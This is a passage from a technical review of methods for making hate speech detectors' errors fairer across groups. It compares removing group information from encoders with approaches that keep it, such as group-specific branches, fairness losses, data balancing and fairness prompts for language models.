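On balanced data, removing nearly all the information about race lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. With the 80% skew, accuracy fell by 14.6 points, to not far above chance. The first step of removal lowered accuracy only a little in every version. With the 80% skew, reducing the probe's accuracy to 75% lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.9 points, and each of the next two steps lowered it by more than six.

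The skew matters because sentiment itself then reveals race. With an 80% skew, anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment can guess the writer's race correctly 80% of the time, so an eraser can't hide race without hiding sentiment too. If a classifier gets the sentiment right for a share a of the training tweets, with errors equally common in both dialects, then guessing race from its answers succeeds with probability

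0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

To bring this down to 55%, a must fall to 58%, close to the 57.8% in the table. For the 70% skew, the same calculation gives 62.5%, and the observed accuracy was 62.8%. For the 60% skew, it gives 75%, but accuracy fell to 69.6%, so Obliviator apparently destroyed more information than necessary.

Akbari and colleagues give the related explanation that a skewed sample biases the estimate of how strongly the vectors depend on race. The test tweets seem to have been balanced in every version, because accuracy before removal falls as the skew grows. If they had been skewed too, race would have helped to predict their sentiment, and accuracy should have risen. The base-rate bound doesn't require any loss of accuracy on balanced tweets. The loss came from the training data, in which signs of happiness were also signs of African American English, so Obliviator removed them.

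The 80% column probably overstates how much accuracy a hate speech detector would lose. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, an 80% skew means that 80% of tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% of those in the other, a gap of 60 points. In Civil Comments, the toxic shares of comments that mention Black people and comments that mention Christians differ by 22 points. The 60% skew is a closer match, with a gap of 20 points. At that skew, accuracy had fallen 2.6 points when the probe was down to 65%, and 6.0 points when it was down to 55%. The dialect datasets may be more skewed than Civil Comments, since annotators marked most of their African American English test tweets as toxic.

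Obliviator also ran without sentiment labels in this experiment. People who train a hate speech detector have labels for their task and can use them to preserve the information the detector needs. In a separate experiment without the artificial skew, Obliviator used sentiment labels and removed race from BERT's vectors with very little loss of sentiment accuracy.

### When the errors stop getting fairer

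The same experiment measured GAP, here between the two dialects, with happy and sad tweets as the classes.

| Best probe's accuracy on race | Balanced | 60% skew | 70% skew | 80% skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.136 | 0.241 | 0.321 | 0.382 |
| 75% | 0.103 | 0.132 | 0.299 | 0.235 |
| 65% | 0.092 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| 55% | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

Removing group information made the errors much more even, but most of the improvement came early. With the 80% skew, the last step, from 65% to 55%, lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and left GAP unchanged. The difference between the shares of tweets classified as happy in each dialect grew from 0.020 to 0.067. With the 60% skew, the last step lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and GAP rose slightly. The step brought a clear improvement only with the 70% skew. Someone who wanted even errors and had no separate reason to hide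 race would usually have done better to stop at about 65%.

GAP never fell below 0.09, even on balanced data. If the test tweets were balanced, GAP has two components:

GAP² = (difference in the share classified as happy)² + (difference in accuracy)²

In the balanced version, removing dialect information reduced the difference between the dialects in the share of tweets classified as happy from 0.108 to 0.024. The difference in accuracy works out at about 0.08 before removal and 0.09 after it. Hiding the dialect doesn't help an encoder that represents one dialect poorly, so a hate speech detector with that problem would probably need more or better training data.

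On the biographies, Obliviator reduced GAP from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT. The last part of the removal was by far the slowest. Without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the best probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

### Stronger encoders lose less

Akbari and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with vectors from larger language models. GPT-2, which is about as capable as BERT, gave a similar curve. Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, kept more accuracy on professions at the same level of gender information. DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model lost only a little accuracy even when the probes did no better than chance, provided Obliviator could use the profession labels.

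The researchers conclude that the accuracy loss depends partly on how a particular model mixes gender with profession, not only on how the two are related in the world. The curves fit this conclusion, but the larger models also have longer vectors (2,048 and 4,096 numbers, compared with BERT's 768), which may leave more room to store gender and profession separately. If the result carries over to hate speech, losses measured with BERT overstate those for current models. The base-rate bound still applies, however good the encoder is.

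### An adjustable gate on hate speech data

For hate speech itself, the closest thing to such a curve comes from Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*. Their method, ConGater, lets the operator adjust the strength of removal after training. It adds a gate after each block of the encoder, which multiplies every number in the vector by a factor between 0 and 1:

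factor = 1 − log₂(1 + ω) ÷ (1 + eᵛ)

A small network computes v from the vector, and the operator chooses ω. At ω = 0, every factor is 1, so the gate has no effect. At ω = 1, the gate can shrink numbers that reveal the dialect to almost zero. The researchers trained the detector only with the gate off or fully on, using five adversaries for the dialect.

The table gives results on FDCL18 with the gate fully on, averaged over three training runs. Each cell shows task accuracy followed by the probes' balanced accuracy at predicting dialect, where guessing gives 50%.

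| Encoder | No removal | Adversary, all weights trained | Gate fully on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | 79.9 / 92.4 | 79.3 / 81.4 | 81.9 / 62.5 |
| BERT | 81.0 / 92.9 | 81.0 / 84.4 | 81.0 / 67.5 |
| RoBERTa | 80.6 / 93.2 | 80.5 / 83.6 | 81.4 / 73.9 |

With BERT, the gate removed more than half of the probes' advantage over guessing without lowering accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points with BERT-Mini and 0.8 with RoBERTa, probably because of the added layers or variation between runs, since the ordinary BERT-Mini detector's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0. Masoudian and colleagues plot the results for the settings in between but don't list the values. As ω rises, the dialect information falls steadily and task accuracy stays roughly level.

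This flat curve is consistent with the steep ones for tweet sentiment. The researchers repeated tweets in the training data so that both dialects were equally common within each label, as in the balanced version of the sentiment experiment, where even near-complete removal reduced accuracy only slightly. The gate also left a good deal of dialect information. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 67.5% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.35, so the dialects' base rates could differ by 35 points without the bound implying any errors. It is unknown how much accuracy the detector would lose on FDCL18 if the gate removed enough information to lower the probe's balanced accuracy from 67.5% to 50%.

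The errors hardly became more even across groups. On FDCL18, the average GAP fell only slightly as ω rose, and Masoudian and colleagues conclude that removing group information doesn't necessarily reduce it. Many individual decisions also changed, even though accuracy stayed stable. One tweet in African American English, which began "why is mother nature mad? somebody must have pissed her off!", was correctly relabeled from abusive to normal, but a harmless tweet by a white user went from normal to hateful.

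The paper counts another change as harmful, in which the detector's decision on a tweet in African American English changed to normal, though the tweet was labelled hateful. The tweet uses a swear word to complain about people who want gifts when they are angry, and asks for food instead. Given how annotators treat the dialect, the label may well be wrong and the new decision right.

### Varying the strength of GetFair

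Chen and colleagues varied λ, the weight on hiding the target group, from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first test on each dataset. Changing λ affected their fairness score, HF, more than F1. HF improved quickly as λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and more slowly from 0.7 upwards. This resembles the early part of the sentiment curves, where fairness improves a lot with little loss in performance. But even the lowest setting puts some weight on hiding the target group, so there is no baseline without debiasing. HF can also look good when only one of the two error gaps is small. Without probes, it is unclear how much group information each setting removed.

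Chen and colleagues also varied the rank of the filter, which limits how many independent numbers the filter can pass on. A higher rank generally lowered F1 and improved HF on Jigsaw, but raised F1 and worsened HF on Measuring Hate Speech. They suggest that a stronger filter removed useful information about the target on Jigsaw, whereas on Measuring Hate Speech it removed noise, which raised F1 but also led to more false positives and false negatives. The increase in errors is an unconvincing explanation for the worse HF, because HF measures how unevenly errors fall across groups, not how many there are.

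A simpler possibility is that rank doesn't measure the strength of removal. A filter with a higher rank can remove group information more precisely, but it can also let more of it through. On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, more of this information may have reached the classifier, which would explain why F1 was higher and errors were less even across groups.

### Projections in word vectors and language models

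Some researchers remove bias from a language model or a set of word vectors before training a detector on it. SentDebias, for example, takes sentences that differ only in their group words, finds the directions along which their vectors differ, and removes those directions from every sentence's vector. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* applied SentDebias to language models used for toxicity detection and concluded that bias in the detector's training data affected fairness more than bias already in the language model, which limits what methods like SentDebias can achieve.

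Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, worked with static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. They used sets of words such as "he" and "she" to compute the main directions that separate the groups. Hard debiasing deletes those directions from neutral words such as "nurse" and places the group words symmetrically around the neutral words. Soft debiasing only shrinks the directions. The researchers then trained small recurrent networks on Skipgram, FastText and GloVe embeddings.

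On 83,077 tweets with known author groups, F1 for hate speech rose or fell by less than one point. On 44,671 posts labelled with the groups they target, F1 for offensive posts fell by 1.1 to 2.3 points with Skipgrams and GloVe and barely changed with FastText. Sun and colleagues suggest that debiasing removes some context, which matters more for these posts because many are hateful only by implication.

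Errors did not reliably become fairer. Most of the detectors did not have a higher false positive rate for women or non-white authors to begin with, so there was little to correct. Hard debiasing slightly improved all three measures of gender bias in the Skipgram vectors, but it made the detector more likely to miss offensive posts about women, relative to offensive posts about men. Soft debiasing had the same effect. These were the only two statistically significant changes among 18 comparisons of target groups, and both had p-values of about 0.04, so they could easily be due to chance.

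Across all the detectors, Sun and colleagues found that those whose embeddings scored better on some measures of bias also tended to miss fewer posts about women, Black people and Asian people, relative to posts about men and white people. The comparison by race is fragile because the dataset has only 660 posts about white people. The study also measured bias in the vectors of single words, not in the detector's representation of a whole post. A detector can still tell "he" from "she" after hard debiasing, so it may have lost very little information about whom a post discusses.

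## Comparisons with methods that keep group information

Removing group information is an indirect way to even out a detector's errors across groups, and in several of the experiments so far it hardly did so. Other methods keep the information. Some use the group to decide how to judge a post, and others train the detector to make its errors more even. If such a method achieves the same fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy, there is little reason to remove group information unless hiding the group is itself a goal.

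### How much hate speech differs between groups

The main argument for keeping group information is that hate against different groups takes different forms. Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Same Same, But Different* that a pattern which predicts toxicity well for one group may predict it badly for another. A detector trained on all groups together mostly learns the patterns of the groups with the most posts, so it can miss an insult that people use only against a small group. Adversarial training could make this worse, because it pushes the encoder to hide anything that reveals the group, including such an insult.

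Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, found that an ordinary BERT detector's accuracy varied widely between groups. On the *Learning from the Worst* dataset, its accuracy was 78% overall, but 86% for posts about South Asian people, 43% for gay men and 41% for Black women. The researchers compared these figures with the number of training posts about each group and with how much of the vocabulary used against it also appears in the rest of the data. Black women had only 144 training posts and an overlap of 0.45, compared with 1,580 posts and 0.79 for Black people in general. Neither factor fully explains the differences, because the detector did better on posts about South Asian people (274 posts, overlap 0.51) than on posts about women (1,652 posts, overlap 0.65).

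There is also evidence that hate against different groups has a lot in common. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write short monologues about 34 groups, used six automatic judges to label the texts, and trained detectors on them. For 12 groups, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, was poor at detecting hate. Training on roughly 2,000 texts about only the group being tested gave an average F1 of 55.6 across these groups. Training on roughly 67,000 texts about all 34 groups gave an average of 79.9, with better results for all 12.

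Much of that difference probably comes from the amount of data. In a test with another model, where every training set had 2,000 texts, training on all 34 groups instead of one raised average F1 only from 70.8 to 72.6. The texts may also be more alike than real hate speech, because the researchers changed only the group's name in the prompt. Even so, the results suggest that a detector should learn mostly from all groups together and only a little from each group separately.

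### A branch for each group

Gupta and colleagues built a detector of this kind. Every comment passes through a DistilBERT encoder and a shared layer, which feed three branches: one for all comments, one for comments about men and one for comments about women. All comments train the shared layer, but only comments about women train the women's branch.

Earlier detectors with a branch for each group labelled every comment in every branch. "I hate men" counted as toxic towards men and non-toxic towards women, so the women's branch learned to treat typical hateful wording as harmless. The new method, conditional multi-task learning, gives that comment no label in the women's branch, so it doesn't affect that branch's loss.

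The researchers trained the detectors on 48,588 comments about men, women or both from the *WILDS* version of Civil Comments. The table gives results for toxic comments as percentages.

| Detector | Recall, men | Recall, women | Precision, men | Precision, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 23.8 | 23.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 |
| Branches, every comment labelled in each | 4.2 | 2.8 | 47.7 | 46.7 |
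| Branches, conditional labels | 28.7 | 31.2 | 55.9 | 53.7 |

The separate classifiers are the better baseline, since the wrong labels had ruined the older branched detector. The new method caught 4.9 percentage points more of the toxic comments about men than the separate classifiers did, and 7.6 more of those about women. It also wrongly flagged more harmless comments, about 4% instead of 3% for men and 5% instead of 3% for women. Lowering the separate classifiers' threshold might have had much the same effect. AUC would help to settle this, but the paper's main results don't include it.

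The difference in recall between men and women was 0.2 points with the separate classifiers and 2.5 points with the new detector. The new detector is less fair by that measure, but it misses fewer attacks on both groups, so most people in either group would presumably prefer it.

All of these detectors are weak. The researchers froze the encoder and trained only the layers after it, and even the best detector missed about 70% of toxic comments. Its overall accuracy was about 86%, compared with about 85% for flagging nothing. They also didn't include a detector with group information removed. Men and women would be a poor test of removal anyway, because their base rates in these data are so close that the theoretical minimum error is tiny. Groups with very different base rates would show more clearly whether separate branches preserve accuracy. Like GetFair, the method needs to know each post's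 target, which annotators supplied here even for the test comments.

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* applies a similar idea to dialect. A general BERT detector scores every tweet. If it flags one, a second program estimates the dialect, and tweets in African American English go to a specialized BERT model for the final decision. This model was first trained on unlabelled tweets by African American authors to learn the dialect, and then only on labelled tweets in the dialect.

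The specialist receives only flagged tweets, so it can remove flags but not add them. For tweets in the dialect, the false positive rate can therefore only fall and the false negative rate can only rise. The paper concludes that the ensemble substantially reduced racial bias with little effect on performance. Penalising the detector for relying on certain words left the bias in place, as did penalising differences between the dialects' scores. The evidence from DWMW17 is limited because its test set had 502 tweets in African American English, and annotators had marked only about 13 of them as harmless.

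### Judging words by their context

Shah and colleagues tried to make accuracy more even without using group labels. Chen and colleagues later tested this method under the name THSD. It is based on the idea that a word like "gay" is harmless in one sentence and hateful in another, so the detector should decide which sense applies before it judges the whole post.

The encoder produces a vector for each token and one for each class name. The detector assigns each token to the class with the most similar vector and adds that class's vector to the token's. The classifier then combines all the tokens. Two extra loss terms push the most common hateful sense in a post to match the post's label and keep the number of different hateful senses small.

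The table compares the method with ordinary BERT on two datasets. The last row gives the spread between groups in percentage points, and all other figures are accuracies in percent. The paper calls this spread the variance, but the numbers match the standard deviation.

| | *Learning from the Worst*, BERT | With word senses | HateXplain, BERT | With word senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test posts | 78 | 77 | 77 | 76 |
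| Average over groups | 71 | 74 | 66 | 72 |
| Worst group | 41 | 56 | 54 | 61 |
| Spread between groups | 14 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

The abstract reports that the method improved average group performance by 4% and worst-group performance by 13%. These seem to be relative gains, each from the dataset where the gain was smaller. An average of 74 is about 4% more than 71, and a worst-group score of 61 is 13% more than 54.

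Accuracy became clearly more even across groups, while overall accuracy fell by one point. On *Learning from the Worst*, accuracy rose from 41% to 59% for Black women and from 43% to 57% for gay men. It fell from 86% to 82% for South Asian people and from 60% to 56% for Hispanic people, who became the group with the lowest accuracy. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers included groups with as few as 25 test posts, where a single decision changes accuracy by four points.

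The paper does not fully explain its HateXplain result. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points for posts about African and Jewish people, but overall accuracy fell, so the detector must have become less accurate on other posts. If those were mostly harmless posts that mention none of the groups, the method may just have made the detector flag more posts. Error rates by group would show whether it did, but the paper reports only accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar groups, the method had the opposite problem and flagged too few posts.

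### Training for equal accuracy

Another option is to make the fairness goal part of the training loss. Suppose the goal is accuracy parity, meaning the same accuracy in both groups. Accuracy itself is no use for training, because it counts right and wrong decisions and a tiny change to the detector usually changes none of them. The GAP loss (for group accuracy parity) therefore compares the groups' ordinary training losses, L₀ and L₁, which change smoothly. Training minimises

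α · L_task + (1 − α) · (L₀ − L₁)²

When α is 1, only toxicity detection counts, and when α is 0, only the difference between the groups counts. All of these losses give extra weight to the rarer label.

Gupta and colleagues state in their 2025 paper on Pareto trade-offs that minimising GAP also minimises the difference in accuracy. This isn't always true, because the loss depends on how confident a detector is as well as whether it is right. For example, a detector might give the correct label a probability of 0.6 for every post about group A. For group B, it might give the correct label a probability of 0.8 in nine posts out of ten and 0.045 in the tenth. The average loss is about 0.51 for both groups, but accuracy is 100% for group A and 90% for group B. In practice, the differences in loss and accuracy tend to shrink together.

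In *Fairly Accurate*, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of the loss on DWMW17, counting hateful and offensive tweets as one class. They started from the most accurate detector and varied α. The BERT results are in percent.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92.03 | 91.76 | 91.50 |
| Accuracy, African American English | 88.13 | 90.62 | 91.45 |
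| Accuracy, other tweets | 94.27 | 92.42 | 91.54 |
| False positive rate, African American English | 12.39 | 9.89 | 8.12 |
| False positive rate, other tweets | 5.27 | 6.48 | 7.89 |

The difference in accuracy fell from 6.1 points to 0.1 while overall accuracy fell by only half a point. These figures probably describe the training tweets, because the false positive rates at α = 1 match those the paper lists for training data. The false positive rates also moved in these directions on test tweets, falling from 13.3% to 8.8% for African American English and rising from 4.6% to 7.3% for the rest.

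Equal accuracy is a questionable goal on this dataset, even though training for it appears to reduce accuracy far less than removing dialect information does. Annotators had marked 97% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, so to agree with those labels more often, a detector mostly has to flag more of the tweets. The accuracies, false positive rates and label counts together imply that the detector flagged about 86% of tweets in the dialect at α = 1 and 89% at α = 0. For other tweets, the share fell from 72% to 71%. If annotators' bias against the dialect produced many of the toxic labels, training for equal accuracy made the detector reproduce that bias more closely.

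Measured by accuracy parity, even Sap and colleagues' detector for the same dataset was biased in favour of the dialect, although it wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets written in that dialect.

Accuracy parity can also conflict with equalised odds. If both groups have the same FNR and the same FPR but different base rates p₀ and p₁, their error rates differ by

e₀ − e₁ = (p₀ − p₁) × (FNR − FPR)

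In the *WILDS* test set, 23.3% of comments that mention Muslims and 9.4% of those that mention Christians are toxic. A detector that misses half of the toxic comments in each group and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones satisfies equalised odds, but its accuracy is 6.3 points lower for comments that mention Muslims than for those that mention Christians. Closing that gap without improving the detector would require unequal false positive or false negative rates.

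### A direct comparison with an adversary

In a 2025 paper, Gupta and colleagues compared keeping group information with removing it. They trained BERT with the GAP loss, with Xia and colleagues' adversary, and with a loss that evens out false negative rates. They used DWMW17 for dialect and WILDS for target gender, and trained each detector five times.

Without any fairness step, accuracy was 88.8% on DWMW17, with a difference of 5.9 points between the dialects. On WILDS it was 84.7%, with a difference of 3.9 points between comments about men and women. All three methods reduced the differences and lowered overall accuracy. Detectors trained with the GAP loss and the loss for false negative rates were equally accurate, but the difference between groups was smaller with GAP, by 0.9 points on DWMW17 and 1.5 on WILDS. The adversary lowered accuracy the most, and when the researchers varied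 α, overall accuracy with this method fell by about as much as the difference between groups did.

This suggests that removing group information sacrifices more overall accuracy to make accuracy equal across groups, but the comparison favours GAP. The adversary's designers wanted to lower false positive rates in African American English, not to equalise accuracy. The researchers also froze BERT, the encoder, and trained only the layers after it. An adversary normally works by changing the encoder, so here it could do little to hide the group while keeping the information the detector needs.

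Another weakness of the *WILDS* result is that a detector that flagged nothing would beat the ordinary BERT on both accuracy and the difference between groups. It would classify about 85% of these comments correctly, and its accuracy would differ by only about 1.5 points between comments about men and comments about women, because toxicity is almost equally common in both. F1 and recall would therefore be more informative.

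The approach has the practical advantage that it can offer a platform many trade-offs at once. The researchers trained a hypernetwork that generates the detector's weights for any α, tracing the Pareto frontier between accuracy and fairness. Producing five detectors this way took about 260 minutes, compared with about 500 for training them one at a time. The same technique should work with any smooth fairness loss, including one for a platform more concerned about missed attacks than equal accuracy. The hypernetwork also traced a frontier for the adversary, so the technique doesn't depend on keeping group information.

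### Changing the training data

Balancing the data is simpler because it needs no new loss. Wang and colleagues compared six ways to make BERT fairer on Civil Comments. Group balance evens out how often each group appears in training, and group-class balance also evens out the labels within each group. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of posts with the group's name swapped for another's. The table covers these three methods and one called causal debias. Each cell shows accuracy, then the gap in false positive rates, then the gap in false negative rates. For race and gender, which have two groups each, a gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. For religion, it is the sum of the three groups' distances from their average.

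| Method | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 78.4 / 0.5 / 10.0 | 88.1 / 0.0 / 12.0 | 85.9 / 5.8 / 30.9 |
| Group balance | 79.3 / 0.3 / 10.5 | 87.3 / 1.7 / 5.4 | 86.8 / 11.5 / 30.3 |
| Group-class balance | 78.0 / 2.4 / 10.6 | 87.0 / 1.0 / 7.3 | 85.8 / 3.1 / 33.1 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 76.8 / 5.9 / 18.5 | 86.7 / 2.0 / 7.6 | 84.8 / 5.7 / 24.1 |
| Causal debias | 78.8 / 3.9 / 8.0 | 86.2 / 0.5 / 10.7 | 86.4 / 8.8 / 30.5 |

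These methods change accuracy by at most two points, but they mostly reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another. Group balance more than halved the gap in missed posts for gender, from 12.0 to 5.4 points, but doubled the gap in wrong flags for religion. Across all six methods and the three kinds of group, one gap shrank while the other grew in 12 of 18 cases. Both gaps shrank in only two cases, both for religion, and accuracy fell by about a point each time. Small differences in the table may be due to chance.

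The results for counterfactual augmentation are also relevant to removal, because both methods teach the detector to ignore which group a post names. For race, augmentation succeeded at this. When the group in a post was swapped, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.5 points, down from 3.2. Yet the gap in missed toxic posts between Black and white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. A detector that barely responds to which group is named can still make very uneven errors, because people write different things about different groups.

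Wang and colleagues also used explanation methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a decision. One use is explanation regularisation, the penalty on group words that the two earlier studies of Gab tried. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations help reduce bias during training and find individual biased decisions, but are unreliable for choosing the fairest of several trained models. A platform would therefore still have to measure error rates by group.

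### Large language models as detectors

A platform that can't retrain a language model can still prompt it to be fair. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The cells have the same format as before.

| Prompt | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of hate speech only | 69.6 / 7.1 / 13.3 | 79.8 / 1.4 / 3.7 | 77.5 / 21.1 / 5.2 |
| With examples | 70.2 / 10.0 / 11.9 | 80.7 / 2.5 / 9.2 | 79.5 / 19.3 / 5.6 |
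| Fairness imagination | 71.2 / 4.0 / 11.6 | 80.4 / 2.1 / 9.2 | 80.8 / 10.5 / 4.3 |
| Fairness instruction | 70.4 / 4.3 / 11.1 | 79.8 / 0.4 / 5.2 | 80.5 / 4.7 / 5.1 |

The fairness instruction did not lower accuracy. For religion, it raised accuracy by three points and cut the gap in wrong flags from 21.1 to 4.7. Only the gap in missed posts for gender grew. This is a better tradeoff between accuracy and fairness than any of the BERT methods achieved, although Qwen started with larger gaps in wrong flags. Qwen's accuracy also remained five to eight points below that of ordinary BERT, which had trained on the dataset's toxicity labels.

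With the same instruction, the gap in accuracy between religions grew from 17.4 to 19.3, even though the gap in false positives shrank a lot. Toxic posts are probably more common for some religions than others, in which case equal error rates don't produce equal accuracy. A platform that judged the instruction by accuracy parity would have rejected it.

Models trained for moderation also perform unevenly. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 7,838 posts, most of them written by language models. Its F1 was 89.6 for posts about religion and 78.3 for posts about sexuality, a gap of 11.3 points. Recall was also lowest for sexuality, at 73.0%, compared with 85.1% for religion. Recall doesn't depend on the share of posts that are hateful, so differences in that share can't explain the whole F1 gap.

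Scores for individual groups ranged from 63.5 for straight people to 92.8 for Christians, a gap of 29.3 points. The score for men was also low, at 73.8. Some of the weakest results are therefore for groups not usually thought of as the main victims of hate speech, and a platform might reasonably care less about this gap than about the weaker detection of hate against sexual minorities.

Training on the *PersonaHate* texts greatly raised F1 but left large differences between groups. The researchers gave each group nearly the same number of texts and made half of them hateful, so a group's name no longer helped to predict the label. Among the 12 weak groups, Qwen-2.5-0.5B's scores still ranged from 67.1 for Asian people to 87.9 for immigrants, so equal base rates in training evidently don't guarantee equal performance.

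The wording of a prompt may matter less than which group is targeted. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to detect hate speech while playing people with different political views. The roles had modest effects compared with the model's size and the group targeted. This doesn't contradict the improvement from the fairness instruction, because a political role isn't a request for fairness.

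None of these three studies removes group information from inside a language model, so they can't show whether prompting or balanced training loses less accuracy than removal does in such a model. The experiment wouldn't be hard to set up for a model whose weights are available. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found a direction for the dialect inside such models and added it while they ran. A new study could project out that direction, or a similar one for a target group, then measure accuracy and both error rates by group and compare the results directly with those from the fairness prompts.
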